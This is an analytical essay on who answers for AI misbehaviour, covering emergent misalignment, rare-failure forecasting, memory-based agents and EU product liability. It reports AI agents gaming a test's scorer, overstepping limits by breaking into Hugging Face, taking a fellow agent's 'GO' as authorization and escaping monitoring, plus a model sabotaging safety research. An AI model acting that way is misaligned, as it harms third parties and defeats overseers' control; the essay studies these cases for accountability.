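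Further training on good examples has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the bad answers. But Dubiński and colleagues gave their models up to 10,000 good examples after the insecure code, and the misalignment still came back when a question looked like a coding task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to doubt quick fixes. In its experiments, a few good examples also undid the damage almost at once, but they differed in length from the bad ones. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the effect mostly disappeared.

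According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a maker can usually avoid the effect by stopping fine-tuning early, since models learn the intended task before they become misaligned. Stopping early kept over 90% of the performance on the task. The paper found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. But *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used different data and produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, so a maker shouldn't assume that a small model is safe. Starting from a better-behaved model doesn't seem to help. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers shaped the text that models learned from at the outset, which made them better behaved, but all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

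A maker who correctly measures a model's overall rate of bad behaviour may still not know which kinds to expect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight kinds separately and finds that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ a lot in which ones they show.

### When a surprise stops being an excuse

Nobody can now fine-tune a model on insecure code and claim that broad misalignment was unforeseeable, because the effect has been reported in *Nature*. As with the cancer detector and the unfamiliar ink, the excuse works only once, since a result is surprising only until people know about it. But here the excuse ended for every maker at the same time, and nobody had to be harmed for the effect to be discovered.

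Besides a list of past surprises, the argument for a responsibility gap therefore needs a reason to think that new ones will keep coming and that makers couldn't reasonably prevent or detect them.

There is some evidence that such surprises continue. Evans's group later trained a model to answer questions about birds using names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. The model began to act as if it lived in the 19th century. When asked for a recent invention, it might suggest the electric telegraph, and it expressed old-fashioned views about women. The researchers found this by accident too, although they probably knew more about strange generalization than anyone else. They have also trained a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler, such as his taste in music, none of which would alarm someone checking the data on its own. The model then called itself Adolf Hitler and adopted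 his politics.

Large AI companies have seen similar effects in more realistic conditions. Evans told 80,000 Hours that researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks in a close copy of the company's normal training, and that the model became broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage safety research. That was a deliberate experiment, but Anthropic had also trained internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what they could do. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that the company had not intended or noticed.

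This last case looks more like an oversight than something unforeseeable. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's own model of this type, a version of GPT-4o, sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and they suspected that the same kind of generalization was the cause. Depending on when Anthropic trained its models, it could have read that report first.

How much a maker can foresee also depends on how generally we describe the surprise. It is now common knowledge that narrow training can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, and this description covers both the bird names and the insecure code. But no one could have been expected to think of the specific possibility that old bird names would make the model sexist. Every later surprise of this type is therefore foreseeable if the general description counts, but hardly any is if only the specific one does.

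A sensible way to choose between them is to ask whether the maker could have acted on the warning. A maker given the general warning about fine-tuning could have asked the model about many unrelated subjects after every round of training, however harmless the data looked. A weapon's bare error rate offers no such guidance. This testing would have exposed the bird model within minutes, but probably not the fish recipes.

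The bad behaviour that remains hard to foresee is therefore the kind that appears only in unusual circumstances and comes from data whose significance the maker had no reason to suspect. That can be enough to excuse the maker, even if the model learns nothing after sale.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

The evidence so far has come from failures, which makes frozen models look less predictable than they are. Researchers have known since about 2020 that some of their properties follow simple curves, called scaling laws. A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as makers add data, computing power and weights. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in 2022 that models still surprise their makers a good deal, because makers can't predict from this curve which abilities the next model will have or what it will do with them.

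To forecast the harm a finished model could cause, its maker has to account for rare events. The maker may test a thousand questions before release, while users will ask billions. If a given answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each use, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million uses.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a model is to fail on a question that it passed in testing. When a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, most testers just record a pass. These researchers instead estimate the probability that the same question would produce the harmful answer if someone asked it repeatedly. They can do this by sampling many answers or, for one exact sentence, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive words. Some questions are much more likely than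 others to produce a harmful answer, even if none of them does during the test.

The method uses the ten questions that came closest. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of failure that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The researchers assume that for large $n$ it follows the curve

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten questions and extend the curve to the number of questions users will ask. The form of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

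For example, suppose one question in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the curve holds, the exponent shrinks by another third each time $n$ grows tenfold, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. So the worst question in 10,000 should produce the harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A maker who had tested only 1,000 questions would probably not have seen any harmful answers, but would have good reason to expect some.

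The team tested the method on Claude models, mainly with machine-written questions meant to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The dangerous mistake here is a forecast that is too low, which happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the questions instead of only the worst ones.

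They also forecast how often different instructions would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases a maker would care about most, where no instruction in the test had yet made the bad option the more likely choice.

An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is often good enough for deciding whether to release a model. If the true rate is between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and people will ask a billion questions, the maker should expect the bad answer to appear at least 1,000 times.

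The method has important limits, most of which Jones and colleagues state themselves. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, far fewer than a popular chatbot receives. The maker must decide beforehand which behaviour to look for. As with the bounds on a cancer detector's errors, the test questions must come from the same source as the users' questions. A curve fitted to Microsoft's mostly short test conversations would not have predicted what Bing did in long ones, and a maker would learn little about the fish-recipe model from a thousand questions that never mention the sea.

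### Predicting success on individual tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict something closer to an instance, namely whether a given model will answer a given question correctly. (This is a different Zhou from the one who built the cancer detector.) They argue that average scores don't help with this, because a model that gets 79.8% on a mathematics contest may be almost certain to solve one problem and almost certain to fail another.

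Their method rates questions and models on the same scales. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of difficulty from 0 to 5 or more on one dimension, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject, or understanding what other people believe. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 existing tasks. The researchers ran 15 language models on these questions and built a profile of each model's abilities by recording the level at which it began to fail on each dimension. For each model, they also trained a simple program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly.

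In their small example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second dimension and the model has only 2. This comparison also explains the failure, which a plain error rate can't do.

The assessors made better predictions than programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, and their advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were new to them. New tasks are the hard case for a maker, and customers will always bring them. The assessors' predictions also pose a problem for Matthias's dismissal of statistical prediction, because they differ from one question to the next. A maker could use them to have the model decline questions it would probably get wrong.

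These predictions are still only probabilities, so they don't give Matthias the guarantee he asks for. They also concern only questions with a correct answer, so an assessor that predicts whether a model can solve an equation can't be used to predict whether the model will declare its love to a journalist. And two questions with identical ratings get identical predictions, even if the model gets one right and the other wrong.

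### The same question, asked again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures how often this happens. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family need the same skill and differ only in details like names, colours or the order of clauses. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

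The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A model counted as reliable on a family only if it answered each of the four questions correctly on all four tries. The same five models were reliable on 86% of families on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91% of the time on a single try and was reliable on 63% of families.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model failed 3% of the time, independently on each try, it would get sixteen right in a row only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$). The best models did much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

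A maker can find the consistent mistakes by testing those exact questions, but testing similar ones doesn't help much. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the other three in its family. When one of the twelve best models made mistakes in a family, it usually made them on just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, but the models made few mistakes on the others. The researchers had checked that the four questions followed the same logic.

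These numbers overstate how unreliable the models are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test. In addition, about three quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. But the numbers still show how much a model's behaviour can vary without any learning.

The maker can reduce part of the variation by making the model always output its most probable next word. It will then give nearly the same answer each time someone asks the same question, although a wrong answer will be wrong every time. She can't reduce the variation from rephrasing this way, because users choose how to word their questions.

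## Agents with fixed weights and changing memory

A model with frozen weights can answer the same question differently depending on what else is in its input, such as examples, documents or last week's notes. If someone gives a language model the lines "cat → tac" and "sun → nus", followed by "dog →", it will probably answer "god". If the first two lines are "cat → cats" and "sun → suns", the same model will probably answer "dogs", even though its weights haven't changed. This is a simple case of in-context learning, and the effect lasts only while the examples are in the input.

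An AI agent can make the effect last. An agent is a language model together with a program that carries out the model's instructions, such as to search a database or send an email, and adds the results to the model's next input. If the program also lets the model save notes and read them later, something that happens on Monday can change what the agent does on Tuesday.

Suppose a shop uses such an agent to answer customers. On Monday, the manager lets a regular customer return a lamp without a receipt, and the agent saves the note "returns without a receipt are fine". On Tuesday, it accepts a lamp from a stranger who has no receipt, which it would have refused on Monday morning. Its weights haven't changed, but the shop's owner would naturally say that the agent had learned the wrong thing.

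### Where the change is stored

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, defines learning in a way that covers this case. Let $w_n$ be the agent's weights, $s_n$ whatever it has stored outside them, and $e_n$ its latest experience. Learning is an update of the form

$$(w_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(w_n, s_n, e_n)$$

If the model is frozen, only the stored part changes:

$$(w, s_{n+1}) = U(w, s_n, e_n)$$

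The shop's agent learns after sale under this definition. Matthias's definition requires that the machine be able to change the rules it acts by while it operates, so whether the agent meets it depends on what we count as the machine.

| What changes | How long the change lasts | Learning, if the machine is the model? | Learning, if the machine is the whole product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until someone retrains or restores the model | Yes | Yes |
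| Stored memory | Until someone deletes or replaces it | No | Yes, if the product wrote it |
| Current input | Until the task or conversation ends | No | Only in a weak sense |

The condition in the second row matters for agents that look things up. If a shop's owner changes the price list, an agent that reads the new list behaves differently, but the owner made the change. If the agent reads a log of its own past actions and acts on it, the agent has changed its own behaviour. The last row is a borderline case because a chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones, as in Bing's long chats, but the influence ends with the conversation.

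Matthias's own examples support counting the whole product. In his section on expert systems, he writes that such a system can extend its database with new rules and facts, and that this "is what constitutes learning". He also describes the Mars rover's stored pictures as genuine experience that the rover acquired by itself. A saved note about receipts is very similar to both.

The note is readable, like the facts in an expert system, so the shop's owner can find and delete it. But an opaque network determines how the agent uses the note, and she can't tell from the weights whether the agent will also start giving refunds on gift cards. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), which compares learning through the input with learning through the weights, suggests that further training can improve how agents use stored experience. The effect of a note therefore depends on both its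 content and the weights.

### One wrong note

Memory makes some mistakes last much longer, because a misunderstanding that would have ended with one conversation can be saved and used in later ones. Suppose a maker sells the agent to 10,000 shops, each copy has a one in 1,000 chance per day of saving a seriously wrong note, and a shop takes 30 days on average to notice and delete it. At any time, about 300 shops will have a wrong note ($10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 30$). If each agent serves 40 customers a day, a single note can affect 1,200 customers in those 30 days.

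The maker could estimate these figures from a trial, but she couldn't tell which shops would have the bad notes. She could also make every note expire after a week, which would cut the number of affected shops to 70 at most. The agent would also forget useful things, such as a supplier's new address, unless somebody told it again.

Her tests before sale have the same weakness as tests of the learning elevator, because both products apply a fixed rule to a history that the maker doesn't know. If she tests the agent only with an empty memory, she tests a state that it will leave on its first day. Fifty possible notes, each either present or absent, allow more than $10^{15}$ memories. Most of these will make no difference to most answers, but she can't check them all to find the ones that do.

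For questions of responsibility, an agent that keeps notes has the main problems of learning after sale. Its copies diverge, and its test results go out of date. But it is easier to inspect than a network that rewrites its own weights, and the maker can return it to its tested state by clearing the notes.

### Do commercial models learn from use?

Research papers from 2026 describe weight updates after release as the exception. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), a language model is deployed as a "static artifact" and gains nothing from its contact with users. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, write that agents trained by reinforcement learning also typically stop learning once deployed. Both papers argue for changing this, which is a reason to emphasise the problem, but their proposals would make little sense if models on the market were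 already updating their weights all the time.

The proposals differ in where the learning happens. *Learning on the Job* (2026) keeps the weights frozen and has agents learn from the feedback that their ordinary work produces. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* describes a system that repeatedly collects records of the model's work on the users' side, trains the model on them on the maker's side, and sends out the improved version. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) present a system that updates an agent's weights while it is in use. On their test task, this helped more with later tasks than in-context learning did, and the agent forgot less.

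These are research systems. None of the papers describes a widely sold language model that updates its own weights from customers' use, though one may exist, since companies don't publish everything they do. The distinction between a maker updating its product and a product learning in use could also become very thin. Behdin and colleagues mention that coding assistants measure how often programmers accept their suggestions. If a company retrained its assistant on these data every few hours and released each new version automatically, it would be hard to say which was happening.

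Matthias's forecast that useful machines would have to learn during operation therefore looks wrong about the weights of most language models, at least so far. His claim that machines would need to adapt has more support. Behdin and colleagues give much the same reason as he did, that conditions keep changing after deployment, and argue that training a model and then keeping it fixed only delays the problem. Matthias didn't foresee that a product could adapt by taking notes while the network inside it stayed the same. If we count the whole product as the machine, an agent of this kind fits his forecast quite well.

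### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Shared notes were central to the break-in. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examined the agents' records with OpenAI's permission. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

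The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find the limit of the models' abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. One left a request for help in a software service that many of them shared, and others found it. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

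Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked another company partly to find a way round that check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include.

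The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other.

The messages also changed what individual agents did. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% soon took part. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. Some agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

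METR's figures are approximate. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators could not query the other model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

### Whether the agents' weights were fixed

The models' weights probably stayed fixed during the attack, though neither METR nor OpenAI states whether they did. OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations, and an evaluation normally measures a model without training it. However, OpenAI removed from METR's report some details about how it had trained and used the main model, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI also writes in its technical report on the incident that it stopped all training related to this model on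 July 25, so some training may have continued until then.

The agents' behaviour can be explained without any change in their weights. Their tendency to leave notes for each other seems to come from earlier training. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes they generalized this to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Training had also rewarded some of the agents that probed their surroundings or used improvised channels. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it erased an earlier message board without realizing what it was. Agents had set up a new one by July 8. Clearing the memory removed what the agents had found out, but they still tended to share what they learned.

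The agents posted their later discoveries on the new board. An agent that arrived on July 11 could use what another had discovered the day before, and an agent's messages remained there even when its own memory reverted to an earlier state. These messages alone could make a group of models with fixed weights behave very differently by the end of a week.

No customer had taught the main model any of this, because OpenAI had never sold it and didn't intend to. (The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9, when the board was already in use.) The incident therefore doesn't fit the usual picture, in which buyers or their surroundings change a machine after it leaves the factory. It also fits poorly with Matthias's account of operating manuals, in which the maker hands control to an operator, because here OpenAI was both maker and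 operator.

### The dispute about foresight

In its first announcement, OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". In its technical report, it later blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. Some experts were surprised too, including Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who wrote about her surprise in a post for Planned Obsolescence.

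But Cotra hadn't been at OpenAI in the preceding weeks, when there were several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 26, METR (2026) published an evaluation in which it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup.
- On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the shared service as a message board during ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
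- On July 5, after the service had broken down, OpenAI found that someone or something had taken over its administrator controls. It made repairs and resumed the cybersecurity tests two days later.

OpenAI accepts that it missed signals. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, it wrote that some of them "should have" led to an earlier response, which is an admission of failure. The technical report says only that they "could have", which concedes no more than a missed opportunity.

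OpenAI might also have prevented the attack with the automated monitors it was already using to read the reasoning that models write down before they act. It didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its monitoring system as of August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. By August OpenAI knew what to look for, so the July version might have done less well. But the agents discussed their plans very openly, so even a mediocre monitor would have had plenty of evidence to detect.

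California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The next paragraph says these models "do not behave predictably".

These two statements are compatible if the first is about the kind of harm and the second is about the particular instance. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted which flaw an agent would find on July 11. But by the end of June the company had evidence that its agents were cheating, communicating and getting past the limits on their internet access. It could have stopped the test or watched it more closely without knowing which company they would attack. Even the choice of Hugging Face had a precedent, since agents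 in training had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, although it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Only the incidents that OpenAI knew about before the attack support the argument about foresight.

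OpenAI's public reply doesn't directly address foreseeability. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson who objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it would be a poor defence against the charge that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger, because a problem that every lab has identified is hardly unforeseeable.

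The case is at an early stage, and the state's allegations are unproven. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws. It wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each defendant $2,500 for every proven violation of the unfair-practices law. Much of the complaint concerns whether OpenAI misled people about its safety measures, so a court could decide a large part of the case without deciding what the company could have foreseen.

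Even if OpenAI as a company could have foreseen the attack, it may be hard to find a person who is to blame for it. The team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who dealt with the July breakdown each had part of the relevant information. According to OpenAI, the leaders didn't realise that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses this as the "many hands" problem, in which a company causes harm but no individual is clearly responsible. The problem can also occur in a bank or a chemical plant with no learning machines. But somebody at OpenAI was presumably in charge of deciding who should hear about such warnings and who could stop a test, and the company has since promised clearer rules on both.

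## The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if nobody at the company was at fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It also mentions products that continue to learn after sale, but puts them under nearly the same rules as frozen products. This may suggest that lawmakers did not think only learning products were hard to foresee.

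### Dates, countries and kinds of harm

The new rules cover products that first go on the market, or into use, after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union corrected the mistake on 7 May 2026. Member states still have until 9 December to change their own laws.

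A directive doesn't apply directly to companies, so each country has to pass its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August 2026. Twelve others had drafts, and five had taken no visible steps. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that the bill had passed. Other countries may have followed in the autumn, but Austria will probably be late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that on 4 December its government had still not put a bill before parliament. Someone injured by a new product in Vienna next week may have to rely on the older Austrian law.

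The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover financial loss alone. Matthias's executive, who missed a meeting because an elevator left him waiting, would therefore get no compensation under these rules, even if the elevator was defective.

Software is a product under the rules, even when customers can only access it over the internet, but information is not. This makes it unclear how far the rules cover what a chatbot writes. In *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, Izquierdo Grau (2026) treats as contentious the case of a user with a fever who asks a chatbot for medical advice.

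### What makes a product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect or than the law requires, so a court doesn't have to ask what the manufacturer knew. The court considers all the circumstances, including the instructions, the foreseeable uses and, under Article 7(2)(c), the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. This ability is only one factor among many, so a heating system isn't defective just because it learns when its owners get up.

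The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, help courts interpret it but don't create rules of their own. In Recital 32, the European Union says learning matters because people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product with the ability "to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Matthias drew almost the opposite conclusion. He excused the elevator's manufacturer because the elevator had changed its own settings, whereas on the EU's view the manufacturer chose to sell an elevator that could do this.

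The directive also conflicts with Matthias's idea that an operating manual transfers responsibility to the operator. According to Recital 31, a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Printing a cancer detector's false-positive rate on the leaflet would not settle whether the detector was safe enough. But a false alarm wouldn't prove that the detector was defective, since the public may not be entitled to expect a test that never gives one.

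The directive uses "control" differently from Matthias's argument, where control depends on prediction. In the directive, a product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes or authorises changes to it, or can supply software updates. A company can have this control over a machine whose behaviour it cannot foresee at all. A chatbot on the company's own servers never leaves its control, while a toy that cannot receive updates usually leaves it on the day of sale. If a manufacturer keeps control after that day, the court can consider when the control ended as well as what the product was like when it was new.

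### Two versions of a shower controller

Suppose a company sells an electronic controller that mixes hot and cold water for showers. One version keeps learning after installation. During a cold winter it learns to open the hot valve further, and on the first warm day of spring it scalds a customer.

The other version uses a neural network that the company trained and froze before sale. It scalds a customer when the hot-water tank is unusually hot and the pressure in the cold pipe suddenly drops, a combination nobody had tested. The company can send updates to both versions over the internet.

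The frozen controller was defective from the day of sale, assuming that the public is entitled to expect a shower not to scald people in these conditions. Its weights haven't changed, so the same sensor readings would have produced the same scalding water in the factory. A manufacturer is normally exempt if a defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but that exemption doesn't apply here.

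For the learning controller, there are two plausible answers. Perhaps the defect arose in winter, when the controller learned the bad setting. Or perhaps it was there from the start, because the company sold a controller that could learn to scald people and didn't add a fixed upper limit on the water temperature. (Such a limit would do the same job as the elevator's five-minute rule.)

The choice makes little difference as long as the company can update the controller. Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer can't use the exemption for later defects if the defect is due to software within its control, and Recital 50 gives machine-learning algorithms as an example. If the company had sold the learning version with no way to update it, it could argue that it no longer controlled the product, which became defective only in winter. The customer would reply that the missing limit was the defect, and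 could cite Recital 32. The recital is most useful in such cases, where a product keeps learning but the manufacturer can't update it.

### What the customer has to prove

In both versions, the customer must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. This could be very difficult for someone who knows nothing about neural networks, so the directive provides several kinds of help.

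If the claim is plausible, the court can make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of what the controller did. The company may also have to compile new documents from its data. If it doesn't disclose what it should, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use. The European Union gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, and a shower that suddenly produces scalding water seems similar. Once the defect is established, the court presumes it caused the injury if this kind of defect typically causes this kind of injury.

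Another presumption applies to complex products. If the customer would still face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, he only has to show that it is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the technologies that can cause such difficulties, and customers don't have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

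A network's opacity, which helps excuse the maker in Matthias's argument, can therefore reduce the proof an injured person needs in court.

Freezing the controller also makes the case easier to prove. An expert can buy another copy, give it the same sensor readings and see whether the water gets too hot. According to Recital 30, a court may find a product defective because another from the same production series has already been proven defective. Comparing copies works less well for controllers that keep learning, because they can diverge as the elevators did. The controller that caused the injury may also have unlearned the bad setting by the time an expert examines it. Its owner would then depend more on the company's records, or on the presumption that applies when a product lacks the record-keeping that the law requires.

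The time limits also differ. A customer normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. But the ten years start again if the product is substantially modified and then supplied again, and under Recital 40 an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification. Where safety law doesn't define the threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new danger or changes or increases an existing one. A company can therefore be liable for longer if it didn't foresee what its product would learn.

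The EU's AI Act, a separate 2024 law that regulates AI systems before and after they reach the market, has a related rule. If a high-risk system keeps learning, changes that its provider specified at the first official assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA treats planned changes to medical devices in much the same way under its change plans.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

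Unforeseeability can still help a manufacturer under one exemption, the development risk defence. The company is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This condition resembles Matthias's premise that makers can't predict their machines, but it is much harder to satisfy. It depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the company's own ignorance is irrelevant. The company must show that the defect itself was undiscoverable, and proving that nobody could have predicted a particular accident is not enough.

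The frozen shower controller shows how large this difference can be. Suppose it has eight sensors, each with 100 possible readings. That makes $100^8 = 10^{16}$ combinations, and a computer that simulated 1,000 of them per second would need over 300,000 years to try them all. But if one combination in a million produces scalding water, three million random tests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the calculation used for the cancer detector.

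The computer could run these in 50 minutes, and no expert would have to judge the results, because a program can check whether the water is too hot. The company could also have tried only the lowest and highest reading of each sensor. There are just 256 such combinations ($2^8$), including some with a very hot tank and very low pressure in the cold pipe.

So the fact that nobody tested an input is weak evidence that nobody could have discovered the problem. The company would have a better case if the failure depended on a physical effect unknown to engineers and therefore missing from every simulation. Even then, the customer could describe the defect as the lack of an upper limit on temperature. Described that way, the defect was easy to discover, because everyone knew that hot water scalds and that neural networks make mistakes.

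As with the surprises from fine-tuning, a lot depends on how generally we describe the defect. The English High Court faced this problem under the old directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions when doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but could not tell which. The court held that the defence wasn't available because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the infection in a particular bag.

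If EU courts applied this reasoning broadly to AI, manufacturers could almost never use the defence, since everyone knows that neural networks fail on some inputs. A manufacturer could object that this knowledge is too general to count as knowledge of a defect. Knowing that some bags of blood carry a particular virus is more specific than knowing that a network will fail somehow. No court has yet decided the question under the new directive, which doesn't apply to any product before 9 December.

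The company that sells the learning controller would find it even harder to defend itself. Engineers already know that a controller can learn a bad setting from unusual weather, and they know how to limit the temperature. The company can argue that nobody could have predicted the exact setting its controller would learn in a particular house, but that only explains why the accident happened on that day. It doesn't explain why the company left out the limit.

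The relevant state of knowledge also isn't fixed at the date of sale. Recital 52 refers to what was discoverable while the product was within the manufacturer's control. Suppose researchers discover a new kind of failure in 2028, as they earlier discovered emergent misalignment, and a controller sold in 2027 then fails in this way and injures someone. If the manufacturer could still have updated the controller, it probably can't defend itself by showing that nobody knew about the failure in 2027. (Article 11 is less clear than the recital, because it mentions the time of sale "or" the period of control.) This applies to frozen products too, so a manufacturer can be expected to know about failures discovered after it froze the model.

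Countries may also abolish or limit the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine that are keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, some with exceptions for particular products. Finland's draft law doesn't include the defence. Someone injured by an undiscoverable defect could therefore get compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

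### Whether Recital 32 covers frozen products

The recital's sentence about "unexpected behaviour" is broad enough to describe almost any large neural network. A customer might want to use it against the maker of the frozen controller, which also behaved in a way nobody expected.

The wording of Recital 32 makes it difficult to apply to the frozen controller. The relevant sentence begins with "Consequently" and follows one about products that learn or acquire new features after sale. The frozen controller didn't develop a behaviour in this sense, because it would have reacted the same way on its first day. The recital's reasoning still applies, because people may expect a frozen controller, as much as a learning one, to have software designed to prevent danger. But the customer doesn't need to rely on a broad reading of the recital, because Article 7 already treats a product as defective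 if it isn't safe enough. Recital 32 mainly prevents a manufacturer from using learning as an excuse.

Some products with frozen weights do fall under Article 7(2)(c) more directly, because it refers to the product's ability to learn and doesn't mention weights. It would be odd if the provision didn't cover the shop's note-taking agent just because the agent had stored a bad lesson in a text file instead of in its weights.

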